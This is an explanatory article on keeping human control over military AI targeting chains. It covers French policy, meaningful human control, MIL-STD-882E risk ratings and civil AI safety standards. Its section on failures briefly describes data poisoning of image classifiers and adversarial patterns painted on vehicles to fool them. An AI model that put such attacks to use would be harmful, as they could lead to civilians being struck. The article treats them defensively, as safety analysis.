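# Human control of AI processing chains in military systems: restricting techniques and requiring human validation

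## The French proposal and the terms it uses

Military artificial intelligence (AI) often works as a chain of software steps. Each step takes the previous step's output as its input, and the chain ends in information, a recommendation or an action. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces named two ways to control such chains in its AI strategy, *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (September 2019). The ministry wrote that security studies that take account of AI's risks may lead it to keep only certain techniques, depending on how critical the function is, or to require human validation at certain stages of the "algorithmic processing chain".

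A security study analyzes how a system could fail or be attacked and what harm would follow. It starts while engineers are still designing the system. Criticality is how much harm a function's failure could cause, given how directly the function leads to that harm. The ministry's first measure is a technique restriction, a rule that allows only certain kinds of AI for a function or bars certain kinds from it. The second is a validation stage, a point in the chain where a person must approve the output before it can continue.

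The ministry's first reason was that AI was unreliable. In 2019 it considered AI a young technology whose results could look absurd to a human observer. An image recogniser could get a picture entirely wrong, and a change to a few pixels could fool it. The ministry cited civilian examples: Google's image recognition had labelled two African Americans as gorillas in 2015, and Amazon's Rekognition had matched 28 members of the US Congress to criminals in 2018. It attributed such errors to unrepresentative training data, faulty algorithms, and components whose behaviour nobody had mastered well enough for their function.

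Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the ministry's remedy does not depend on how often AI fails. The ministry undertook to set a "juste niveau" (right level) of trust and robustness for each application according to its criticality. Rora, an application that appears in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025), identifies spare parts from photographs. If Rora errs, a mechanic fetches the wrong part, but if a program using the same technology mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher and nobody catches the error, the passengers may die.

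A risk analysis determines the right level, and the ministry promised to carry out this analysis systematically from the design phase. Analysts identify a system's most critical functions and derive requirements for development, for qualification (the formal tests before a system enters service) and for monitoring in service. Technique restrictions and validation stages are requirements of this kind, and both are easier to impose early. Replacing a neural network is far cheaper in a design than in a fielded weapon. Designers also have to plan for the screen, the trained person and the seconds or minutes that a validation stage needs.

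The ministry did not consider testing sufficient on its own. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also set requirements for how engineers build critical software, but the ministry acknowledged that the existing methods did not suit neural networks. When no accepted method can show that a technique is dependable enough for a function, the cautious choice is to exclude the technique from that function.

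### The wording in French and English

In the French sentence, "pourra conduire" means "may lead", so a security study can end in a technique restriction, a validation stage, or neither. If a study does lead to a validation stage, that stage is "obligatoire" (mandatory). The ministry's English edition, *Artificial Intelligence in Support of Defence*, has no equivalent of that word, so an English reader could take the validation to be either a check that blocks the chain or a much weaker one that operators may skip when they are busy.

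The English translation also obscures the next recommendation. In French, the recommendation is to build the peculiarities of AI into analyses of "sûreté de fonctionnement", to set the right level of trust and ensure that human control remains. "Sûreté de fonctionnement" is the usual French engineering term for dependability, which means that a system does its job without failures its users cannot accept. The ministry translated it as "operational security", which to an English-speaking officer normally means keeping plans and movements from the enemy. Someone who read only the English might conclude that the measures guard mainly against spies and hackers, but the French term covers accidents and faults as well as attacks.

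The French edition also contains a diagram that relates the risk of an AI technique to the criticality of the function. The diagram has three zones, in which the risk is acceptable, tolerable with special measures (technical measures or rules of organisation and use), or inadmissible "en l'état actuel des connaissances" (in the present state of knowledge). According to the label on the last zone, the ministry does not authorise the technique for that function. The techniques shown are rule-based systems, neural networks, and neural networks with an extra algorithm to keep their behaviour within bounds. The examples of software range from Netflix-style film recommendations to critical software that contributes to flight safety.

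Under this scheme, the ministry restricts a technique only for specific functions. It can bar neural networks from one step of a chain and allow them in the next. The bar is provisional, since better verification methods could move a technique out of the forbidden zone. Human validation would fit the middle zone, as a rule of use that makes a risk tolerable, although the labels do not mention it.

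The approach has survived, with one change. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces issued a new AI strategy in January 2024 and created an agency for military AI, AMIAD, that May. In January 2025 its Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body promised in the 2019 strategy, published the opinion that mentions Rora. The English version of that opinion uses "dependability", which is the better word. The committee also asked for requirements "proportionate to the expected benefits and the risks to be avoided". The 2019 strategy tied the level of the requirements to criticality and left benefits out. Counting benefits gives officials an argument for accepting more risk from a system they find very useful.

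### An example chain

A hypothetical processing chain for air strikes helps show where the two measures could apply. A drone films a road, software and people process the footage, and the chain ends in either an attack or a decision not to attack.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | An order on where and when to look | Video and stills, with times and coordinates |
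| Detecting objects | The images | Boxes around things that may matter, each with a confidence score |
| Classifying objects | The picture inside each box | A label such as "truck" or "rocket launcher", with a score |
| Combining with other intelligence | Labels and positions, intercepted calls, written reports, older images | One record per object: what it is, whose it is, where it has been |
| Nominating and ranking targets | The records and the commander's priorities | A ranked list of proposed targets |
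| Choosing a weapon and estimating civilian harm | A proposed target, its surroundings, the weapons at hand | A recommended weapon and aim point, with an estimate of civilian casualties |
| Authorising and carrying out the attack | The full proposal | A refusal, or an order and a strike |
| Assessing damage | New images of the place | A report on the effects, which may put the target back on the list |

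In this scheme, a nomination is the chain's proposal to treat a particular object or person as a target. Software for several of the steps exists or is expected. The ethics committee of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces described DeMAIA, a detection system that processes the feeds from six cameras on a Griffon armoured vehicle and draws a red rectangle around equipment or people up to three kilometres away. Its other examples include a system that pre-selects objects in satellite or aerial images and combines them with written reports, and tools that refine collateral damage assessments and the choice of weapon.

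An early error looks more credible as it moves down the chain. Suppose the classifier labels a bus as a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.7. The next step finds a suspicious radio call from the same district and adds it to the record. The authorising officer then sees a ranked target supported by two sources, with a casualty estimate based on the assumption that nobody inside the vehicle is a civilian, and may never see the classifier's score.

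Errors also accumulate across steps. If detection, classification and combination are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right for about 86% of objects (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Real errors are seldom independent, because one bad image can cause errors at every step. Even so, the chain cannot be right more often than its least accurate step unless something later in the chain corrects mistakes, which a validation stage is meant to do.

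### Kinds of AI and the person in the loop

In 2019 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces divided AI into two main branches, and restricting techniques often means choosing between them. One branch is rule-based AI, in which people write the rules. At the nomination step, for example, a rule might take an object off the list if it is within 300 metres of a hospital. An engineer can check that the software applies the rule, and a lawyer can object to the distance chosen.

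Learned AI gets its behaviour from data. Engineers give a program a large set of examples with the right answers attached, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its own answers match. Neural networks, the leading kind of learned AI, consist of many layers of such numbers. Engineers don't write down what separates a launcher from a bus, and they can't simply read it off the numbers afterwards. The ministry also saw a drawback in rules, which make good use of experts' knowledge but fail when a problem is too broad for anyone to model properly. Neural networks were the leading technique for images, sound and text. A ban on learned AI would therefore most affect detection and classification, because those steps depend on it most.

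Whether the example chain is a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon system depends on its final step. A decision-support system informs or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, although the term has no agreed definition, according to *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre. A small change can turn the first kind of system into the second. A 2011 British defence ministry doctrine note, quoted in *Killer Robots* (2013) by the campaign group Article 36, considered an unmanned aircraft that finds and reports a target, after which a person authorises the attack. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The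 same change to the example chain would remove the human authorisation and could leave every earlier step as it was.

The French proposal, drafted at the Ministry of the Armed Forces, covers decision support as well as weapons. It criticizes the dominance of "killer robots" in the ethical debate about military AI. It also states that France does not plan to develop fully autonomous systems that entirely escape human control in the definition and execution of their mission. This commitment is narrow, because a weapon that picked its own targets within a mission defined by a commander would not obviously break it.

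Engineers and officers describe a person's place in a system as in, on or out of the loop. With a person in the loop, the system waits for approval before acting. With a person on the loop, it acts unless that person intervenes. With the person out of the loop, it acts on its own after activation. A validation stage puts a person in the loop at only one step, so an official who says that a weapon has "a human in the loop" gives little information without naming the step. For example, the same chain could run detection with nobody in the loop, ranking with an analyst on the loop, and the attack with an officer in the loop.

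### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The usual name for the standard that such arrangements should meet comes from the 2013 paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that shares its name with the treaty article requiring states to examine the legality of new weapons. The group released the paper on 23 April 2013, as it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, along with a press statement titled *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

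A month earlier a British defence minister had told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise but wanted to know what it meant. Nobody envisages a weapon that operates without a person having set some parameters of its mission, so in the thinnest sense human control is always there. The word "meaningful" was a demand for more, and the group listed three minimum requirements:

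- The operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each object as a target, the mission's objectives, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon.
- A person starts the attack by a positive action.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

The group wanted this control over each individual attack. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that the phrase then spread without that condition. Some people meant control over weapon systems in general, while others meant control over certain functions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes it briefly as control over the selection and engagement of targets, the "critical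 functions" of a weapon. "Critical" has a different meaning in a French security study, where a critical function is any function whose failure could do great harm. In the example chain, that could well include classification or the estimate of civilian casualties.

By 2016, the list in Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* had grown to include predictable, reliable and transparent technology and the potential for a person to intervene in time. As a working definition, people have meaningful human control over an attack when those who decide on it understand the target, the setting and the likely effects, start it by a deliberate act while they still have time to refuse, and answer for the result. People still disagree about how much understanding is enough, and no treaty is about to settle the question. A UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a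 treaty on autonomous weapons, after American and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The French recommendation of 2019 uses the term "contrôle humain" with no adjective, and so leaves open the question that Article 36 put to the British. A validation stage ensures that a person acts deliberately, but not that they understand what they are approving, and early advocates of "meaningful human control" thought the act worth little without that understanding. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) took as a premise that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in any substantive sense.

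## How a risk analysis finds the critical functions

The French ministry made both of its measures depend on how critical a function is. The US Department of Defense published a procedure for working this out in *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires designers to follow that procedure.

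MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 edition, is still in force with one amendment. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the amended version of 27 September 2023 as current, and the Department of the Air Force's local safety rules of May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cite the standard. The amendment added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction that programs identify requirements for reducing it. None of the changes listed in Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023) deals with AI.

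The next edition of the standard, MIL-STD-882F, might address AI, which is among its planned subjects according to Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the US Army's aviation and missile safety office. By October 2024 a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the existing standard, but the revision still needed approval, according to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*. Until the new edition appears, analysts have to apply a procedure written for conventional software to machine learning.

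### Describing the function and its use

Analysts start by writing down what the system does. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a working guide to the standard, tells them to break the system into functions and make two lists, one of what the specifications say the system does and one of what the analysts think it could do. The second list matters most for commercial products, which often have functions the buyer did not ask for. For example, an object detector bought to find vehicles may also detect people.

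The description has to include how the output is used. If the classifier in the example chain only shows an analyst where to look, a wrong label wastes a minute of the analyst's time. If the ranking software uses the label to propose targets, the same error can put a bus on a target list.

Analysts also have to decide what to count as part of the system. If they count only the drone, they will study whether it might crash but never examine the classifier at headquarters. Mutuel argues for a much wider boundary that includes the command post, other systems, friendly forces and noncombatants.

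### Listing failures and attacks

For each function, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities give analysts four scenarios to consider. Applied to the classifier, they look like this:

- The function is unavailable. The classifier crashes and a rocket launcher passes unnoticed.
- The function gives a wrong or degraded result. The classifier labels a bus as a launcher.
- The function works out of sequence. The classifier labels an image before the coordinates update, so a correct label goes to the wrong place.
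- The function works at the wrong time. The label arrives after the launcher has left and a bus has parked in its spot.

People can also die when every component works as specified. Suppose an officer orders a strike on a correctly labelled launcher, and a bus stops beside it before the weapon arrives. If nobody is assigned to look again, the strike could kill the passengers. The Army safety office uses system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such cases. Analysts start with the system's instructions rather than with broken parts. For each instruction, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong moment, stop it too soon or continue it too long. When the office tried the method on a planned family of Army aircraft, the analysts found interfaces that were missing from the design. Mutuel, however, does not consider STPA a complete solution for AI.

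A wrong label can have an accidental or a hostile cause. A common accidental cause is training data that does not resemble the conditions in which the system will be used. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, studied this problem for the US Navy using a hypothetical system. Two robots must deliver hazardous packages to one particular person, whom a neural network recognises in profile. A delivery to anyone else counts as a catastrophe. The developers have only some real pictures of the recipient and many synthetic ones, and the buildings, rain and night lighting in the background are also synthetic. Such a network could do well on test images from the same simulator and then mistake a stranger for the recipient on a real street.

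Changed conditions have a similar effect. A classifier trained on summer images may not know what a truck looks like under snow.

An attacker can tamper with the training data, for example by adding pictures of launchers labelled as buses, which is called data poisoning. An attacker can also deceive the software without changing it, perhaps by painting a pattern on a launcher's roof. Ordinary tests are of little use for assessing either danger. An error rate of 2% on a random sample measures how often a classifier fails on images that occur by chance, but an enemy who finds a pattern that fools it can paint that pattern on every vehicle.

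Attacks also weaken a standard engineering remedy, installing a second component in case the first fails. Two classifiers trained on the same poisoned pictures are likely to make the same mistake. The US directive on autonomous weapons therefore calls for safety engineering, protection against tampering and cybersecurity together, in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from an American systems-engineering research centre, recommends that testers search for conditions that disprove a system's safety assumptions. Such a search resembles what an attacker does much more than measuring average accuracy does.

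### Tracing each failure to a harm

Analysts next follow each failure down the chain until it either harms someone or is stopped. They often draw a fault tree, a diagram with the harm at the top and the events that could combine to cause it underneath. For example, a bus is attacked only if the classifier mislabels it, the software that combines intelligence fails to contradict the label, and the officer approves the strike. If these three events are independent, the probability of the attack is the product of their probabilities.

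The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function difficult to determine at best, and rules out basing it on historical data because most software is specific to its application. The joint guide therefore sets the probability of software failure to one. This shows how much protection the rest of the system would give if the software failed, and doesn't mean that the software always fails.

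In the bus example, both software events then have a probability of one, so the probability of the attack equals the probability that the officer approves it. If the officer would approve one false nomination in ten, the rest of the system lets through one in ten of the classifier's false nominations.

### Rating severity and control

MIL-STD-882E has four severity categories. A failure is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A Marginal failure could cause someone to miss a day of work, and a Negligible failure would cause less harm than that. Analysts rate each function by its worst plausible failure, before counting any safeguards.

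For hardware, analysts combine severity with probability. For software, they replace probability with how much control the software has, and combine that rating with severity to get a criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware, with no safe way for anyone or anything to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
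| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but leaves time for independent safeguards; or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
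| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much safety work the developers must do, which the standard calls the level of rigour. At index 1 they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of the design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

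Unlike the French diagram, this matrix has no forbidden zone. If a team skips the work for index 1, it must record the risk as High. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the work or to seek formal acceptance of the risk.

The severity scale also gives one death and forty deaths the same top rating, Catastrophic. Almost any step in a chain for air strikes could contribute to a death, so nearly all of them get that rating. Only the control category can then distinguish between steps, and it depends heavily on what people in the chain do.

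### How a human check lowers the rating

If a classifier's label could trigger an attack that nobody had a chance to stop, the classifier would be in category 1, with an index of 1. If an officer has to approve each attack, and has time, separate information and other safeguards to rely on, the developers can argue for category 3. The index then becomes 2, and they no longer have to analyse the code.

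Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend looking for this kind of change because they think developers probably can't complete all the tasks for index 1 on a machine-learning function. One standard task is to check that the tests exercise every condition in the code. This reveals a lot about a conventional program but little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends mainly on its learned numbers. They advise giving the software less control, for example by putting a human operator into the loop. They would also accept conventional hardware or software as a check on the function, and they want developers to justify any function that has neither a human nor a conventional check.

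This is reasonable if the check works. An error that someone will probably catch is less dangerous than one that goes straight to a weapon, so it makes sense to spend the most effort on the second kind.

The lower rating is wrong if the officer approves whatever appears. Category 3 requires independent safeguards for each hazard and more than one source of safety information. An officer who sees only the chain's own picture, label and casualty estimate has one source, and an officer who has no time to refuse isn't a safeguard. The classifier then belongs in category 1 or 2, both of which have an index of 1 when people could die, and the developers must do the analysis that the lower rating would have let them skip.

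An optional appendix to the standard rates a software defect by how many independent interlocks or human actions remain to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. The risk is High with no working safeguard, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. Under this guidance, if an officer's approval is the only safeguard, it lowers the risk only from High to Serious, even if the officer is careful.

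The difficulty with neural networks remains at the lower index too. Developers at index 2 still have to analyse the architecture and design, and Nagy and Sivapragasam's list of open questions includes what such an analysis means when "even the developer has limited understanding" of how the network works.

### 293 nominations a day

A calculation shows how many errors the person at the end of the chain may have to correct. Suppose the example chain examines 10,000 objects a day, of which 100 are lawful targets. The classifier finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. For simplicity, every flagged object becomes a nomination.

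| | Lawful targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominated | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not nominated | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier gives the right answer for about 98% of all objects, but only 95 of its 293 nominations (32%) are correct. Other objects outnumber targets by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 2% of them produces 198 false nominations. For 95% of the nominations to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 5 of the 9,900 other objects, or 0.05%.

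This is why classification can be as critical as the final step. Even if the software that transmits the order and guides the weapon works perfectly, the weapon could still hit a bus that was misclassified as a target. Some of the 198 false nominations will be rocks or wrecks, and the combination step may remove others. The person who authorises attacks is left to catch the rest, and may have to reject two out of three nominations, with one arriving every five minutes around the clock. If validators stopped nine out of ten false nominations, an assumed rate, about 20 a day would still get through.

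The officer also can't act on the five missed targets, because they never reach the list. If they are rocket launchers, they may fire at the officer's own side. A validation stage at the end of the chain can catch false nominations, but finding missed targets requires someone to look at what the classifier rejected.

### Deriving requirements

Once analysts know which functions are critical, they write requirements to reduce the danger. MIL-STD-882E ranks the possible measures from most to least effective. The examples in this table apply the ranking to the classifier.

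| Type of measure, most effective first | Example |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard by choosing another design | Use labels only to direct an analyst's attention, never to nominate targets |
| Alter the design to reduce the risk | Nominate an object only if two different kinds of sensor agree |
| Add an engineered safeguard | Block nominations from outside the area where the classifier was tested |
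| Add a warning | Alert the officer when an image looks unlike the training data |
| Rely on procedures and training | Teach officers to check the image before they read the label |

For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, the standard advises against relying on the last group alone. A validation stage spans more than one row. Software that withholds an order until someone approves it is an engineered safeguard, but whether that person refuses a bad nomination depends on procedures and training. A technique restriction changes the design, so it can rank near the top. On this ranking, the two French measures are not interchangeable, and human validation is weak as the only protection against a lethal error.

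A requirement also has to be specific enough to test. Testers can measure whether a system meets "The classifier shall wrongly flag no more than 0.05% of non-targets in daylight over the approved area", but not whether it meets "The classifier shall be accurate". The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities want a record that links each hazard to a requirement, the part of the design that meets it and the test that proves it. An engineer who wants to relax the 0.05% limit two years later can then see that it protects people on buses.

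### What can defeat the analysis

The 95% detection rate and the 2% false-alarm rate are the weakest numbers in the calculation, because they only hold in conditions like those of the test. Suppose that in snow the classifier finds 80% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. It would then make 575 nominations a day, of which 80, or 14%, would be correct. Before the first winter, nobody would know whether the true figures were better or worse. The American standard avoids this problem when it sets the level of rigour, because its matrix leaves out probability. But an official deciding whether to accept the remaining risk still faces the problem, because that decision involves some belief about how often people will die.

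Approving the system only for conditions that testers have covered helps until the software changes. The Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on testing AI-enabled systems, warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. A new version of the classifier may need new tests even if the weather and the targets stay the same.

A change in how the chain is used can do as much damage, even if the software stays the same. If commanders move the chain to a district with only 10 lawful targets among 10,000 objects, and both error rates stay the same, it will make about 209 nominations a day, and fewer than 5% will be correct. "95% detection, 2% false alarms" would be an accurate description of both deployments. The use can also change less noticeably, for example when a tool for directing analysts' attention begins to feed the target list.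 MIL-STD-882E recommends that engineers rate old software again when they connect it to a larger group of systems, but this depends on somebody noticing that the connection matters.

Labelling a tool "decision support" can also hide a critical function. Developers might put a nomination tool in category 4, since it only informs a person, or even in category 5, but the standard's wording doesn't allow this. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses for things whose worst consequence is Marginal or Negligible. Information that could lead to a death is "safety-critical", and Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that software supplying it must go in category 3 or a stricter one. The matrix still has a box for category 4 software with Catastrophic consequences, so a developer in a hurry could choose it and get an index of 3, which requires no analysis of the design or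 the code.

The UK MoD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a policy on military AI, explicitly covers AI in decision-support tools and object recognition for surveillance. Someone therefore has to assess these tools, which guards against overlooking them entirely, although the assessor could still underrate them.

### Assessing the system again during deployment

The most general remedy for all these problems is to keep repeating the analysis after the system enters service. MIL-STD-882E requires the program office to maintain its hazard record for the life of the system and to account for changes in software, users, interfaces and missions. If a risk turns out to be higher than people thought, an official must formally accept it again. Mutuel proposes that the commands receiving an AI system should monitor it and report to those who manage its risks.

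For the example chain, monitoring could begin with analysts using other sources to check 100 randomly chosen nominations each week. They would expect about 32 to be correct. If only 14 were, the cause would probably be either conditions the classifier couldn't handle or targets becoming rarer. The command could suspend nominations from that area while engineers repeated the tests and reconsidered the rating.

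Missed targets are much harder to monitor. The classifier misses 5 targets a day among the 9,707 objects it doesn't nominate, so a random sample of 1,000 of those objects would contain, on average, about half a target. Analysts would have to examine thousands of images to learn whether the number of misses had doubled.

Monitoring also depends on knowing whether the classifier was right. After a strike, a burned-out vehicle may not show who was inside. There is even less evidence when a nomination is refused, since nobody may ever visit the place. An enemy with a pattern that deceives the classifier can also save it for an important attack, so months of good figures offer little reassurance.

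## Restricting which AI techniques may be used

Under MIL-STD-882E, a criticality rating determines how much safety work developers must do. A technique restriction goes further by using the rating to decide which methods they may use. The most detailed schemes for this come from civilian engineers, who designed them for factories, cars and airliners.

### From a rating to a permitted technique

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. The more risk a function has to remove, the higher its level. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) says the standard can cover decision-support tools if wrong results could affect safety. Leaving the final decision to a person therefore doesn't by itself exempt a system from the standard.

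Engineers use two tables to choose techniques based on risk. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that the first converts features of the risk into an integrity level, and the second converts that level into safety measures. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, considers three features: how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the harm. The standard assigns the top level, D, only to the worst combination of these features.

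*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives an example from the second table, where the standard highly recommends graceful degradation for handling software errors at level C. Graceful degradation means the system keeps working in a reduced form after a fault. At level D, the standard also calls for independent parallel redundancy, so that one channel can fail without stopping the function. Engineers usually have some choice, because several combinations of measures can satisfy the same level.

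Such tables can also discourage a technique. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, lists AI as a way of correcting faults. According to *AI at work* (2021), this use is "neither recommended nor not recommended" at level 1, the lowest. At levels 2 to 4 it is "not recommended", and developers who choose it anyway must justify their decision.

This entry concerns software that corrects faults, so it is much narrower than a ban on AI at the higher levels. It doesn't cover the classifier in the example chain, which recognises vehicles. *AI at work* pointed out that the standard didn't consider learning systems at all. A team that wanted to put a neural network in a safety system would have found that the standard neither permitted nor prohibited it.

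### Classes of technique and levels of use

The international standards bodies addressed this gap in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469. The same text appeared in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It has three classes of AI technology:

- **Class I:** Engineers can develop and review the technology with existing safety standards.
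- **Class II:** Existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest.
- **Class III:** Existing standards don't work, and nobody knows other methods that would reduce the risk enough.

A model's class depends on how well people can check it. A simple formula is in Class I if an engineer chose its parameters by hand. A learned model can also be in Class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training. Deep neural networks are more likely to be in Class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them can be in Class I.

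TR 5469 combines each of these classes with each level of use. Existing methods suffice for Class I at every level, so the table shows only Classes II and III.

| Level of use | Role of the AI | Class II | Class III | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | Extra requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| A2 | Part of such a system, for example for diagnosis, without automated decisions | Extra requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
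| B1 | A development tool only, for a function that can decide automatically | Extra requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| B2 | A development tool only, for a function that can't decide automatically | Extra requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Extra requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Existing methods | Existing methods | Possible |

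The Class III column resembles the forbidden zone in the French ministry's diagram and is just as provisional, because it describes what engineers knew when the report came out. The level of use measures only how directly the AI acts on a safety function, so a team still has to rate the severity of a failure separately. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it binds developers only if a customer or regulator has adopted it.

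The scheme fits the example chain awkwardly. A safety function is one that achieves or maintains a safe state. For air strikes, that could be whatever prevents an attack on a bus, including the officer's approval, because non-technical measures count. The classifier is outside that function but affects it by sending the officer 198 false nominations a day. TR 5469's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. The classifier therefore belongs in level C at best and should not learn in service. If software used the classifier's labels to release weapons automatically, A1 would be the closer match.

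Level D requires real separation. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) gives an example from hydrogen-powered ships. An AI estimates how fast gas is leaking during refuelling and forecasts where it will spread, so that operators can act early. If the AI is wrong, a conventional controller still stops refuelling once the gas reaches its flammable limit.

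Unlike measuring hydrogen, recognizing a bus can't be done with a simple sensor, and Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that conventional controllers may not handle images reliably. A targeting chain may therefore have no independent backup like the one that keeps the ship safe, and without one it can't qualify for level D.

TS 22440, the technical specification succeeding TR 5469, is meant to contain actual requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes the specification's first part as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

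### Civil aviation

Under the DO-178C standard, aviation regulators expect developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it. But a neural network has no line of code that implements a requirement such as "do not mistake a bus for a launcher". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier study that describes the link between requirements and implementation in such systems as "statistical rather than deterministic".

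The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been extending its guidance to more techniques and uses. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its concept paper, which covers machine learning that assists or cooperates with people. EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 for comment in June. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which includes rule-based systems. It also explores advanced automation, where the human user may be absent during the operation.

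Much of this is still in draft. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. A separate industry standard, ED-324, had a target date of December 2026.

According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA requires applicants to show that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the range of conditions for which they designed the system. EASA suggests dividing that range into small cells and checking how much data each contains and how stable the model is there. Splitting each condition into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells for three conditions and 10 billion for ten. A targeting classifier would have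 to cope with light, weather, season, terrain, viewing angle and camouflage, among other things.

The agency's recent summary contains no specific rule on online learning. In September 2026, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. It asked for control over which version is in use and for monitoring of data drift, a growing difference between the data a model receives and the data it learned from. A network that changed itself in flight would have trouble meeting the request for version control, because there would be no fixed version to approve. The new guidance on reinforcement learning doesn't remove this difficulty, because developers can train a program by trial and error and then freeze it before use, without letting it keep learning in flight.

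All of these are civil standards and guidance, and there is little public evidence that armed forces have adopted them for weapons. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) does cite a 2025 conference paper by de Cacqueray and colleagues that surveys initiatives suitable for "AI-Based Military Products". This suggests that engineers are looking for methods they could use, but not that any defence ministry requires them.

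### The French ethics opinion of 2021

On 29 April 2021, France's Defence Ethics Committee issued the defence ministry's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems*, with six principles and 25 guidelines. The committee proposed restricting weapons' capabilities rather than banning specific algorithms.

The committee rejected what it called lethal autonomous weapon systems, meaning systems programmed so that they can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework, particularly the rules on which targets to engage, and can compute decisions to act without a commander's assessment of the situation. It held that France should not use, manufacture or export them, because they would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the state can freely dispose of its armed forces, offer no assurance of complying with the law of armed conflict,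 and contradict military ethics. The government had already renounced such weapons, promising in 2019 that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day".

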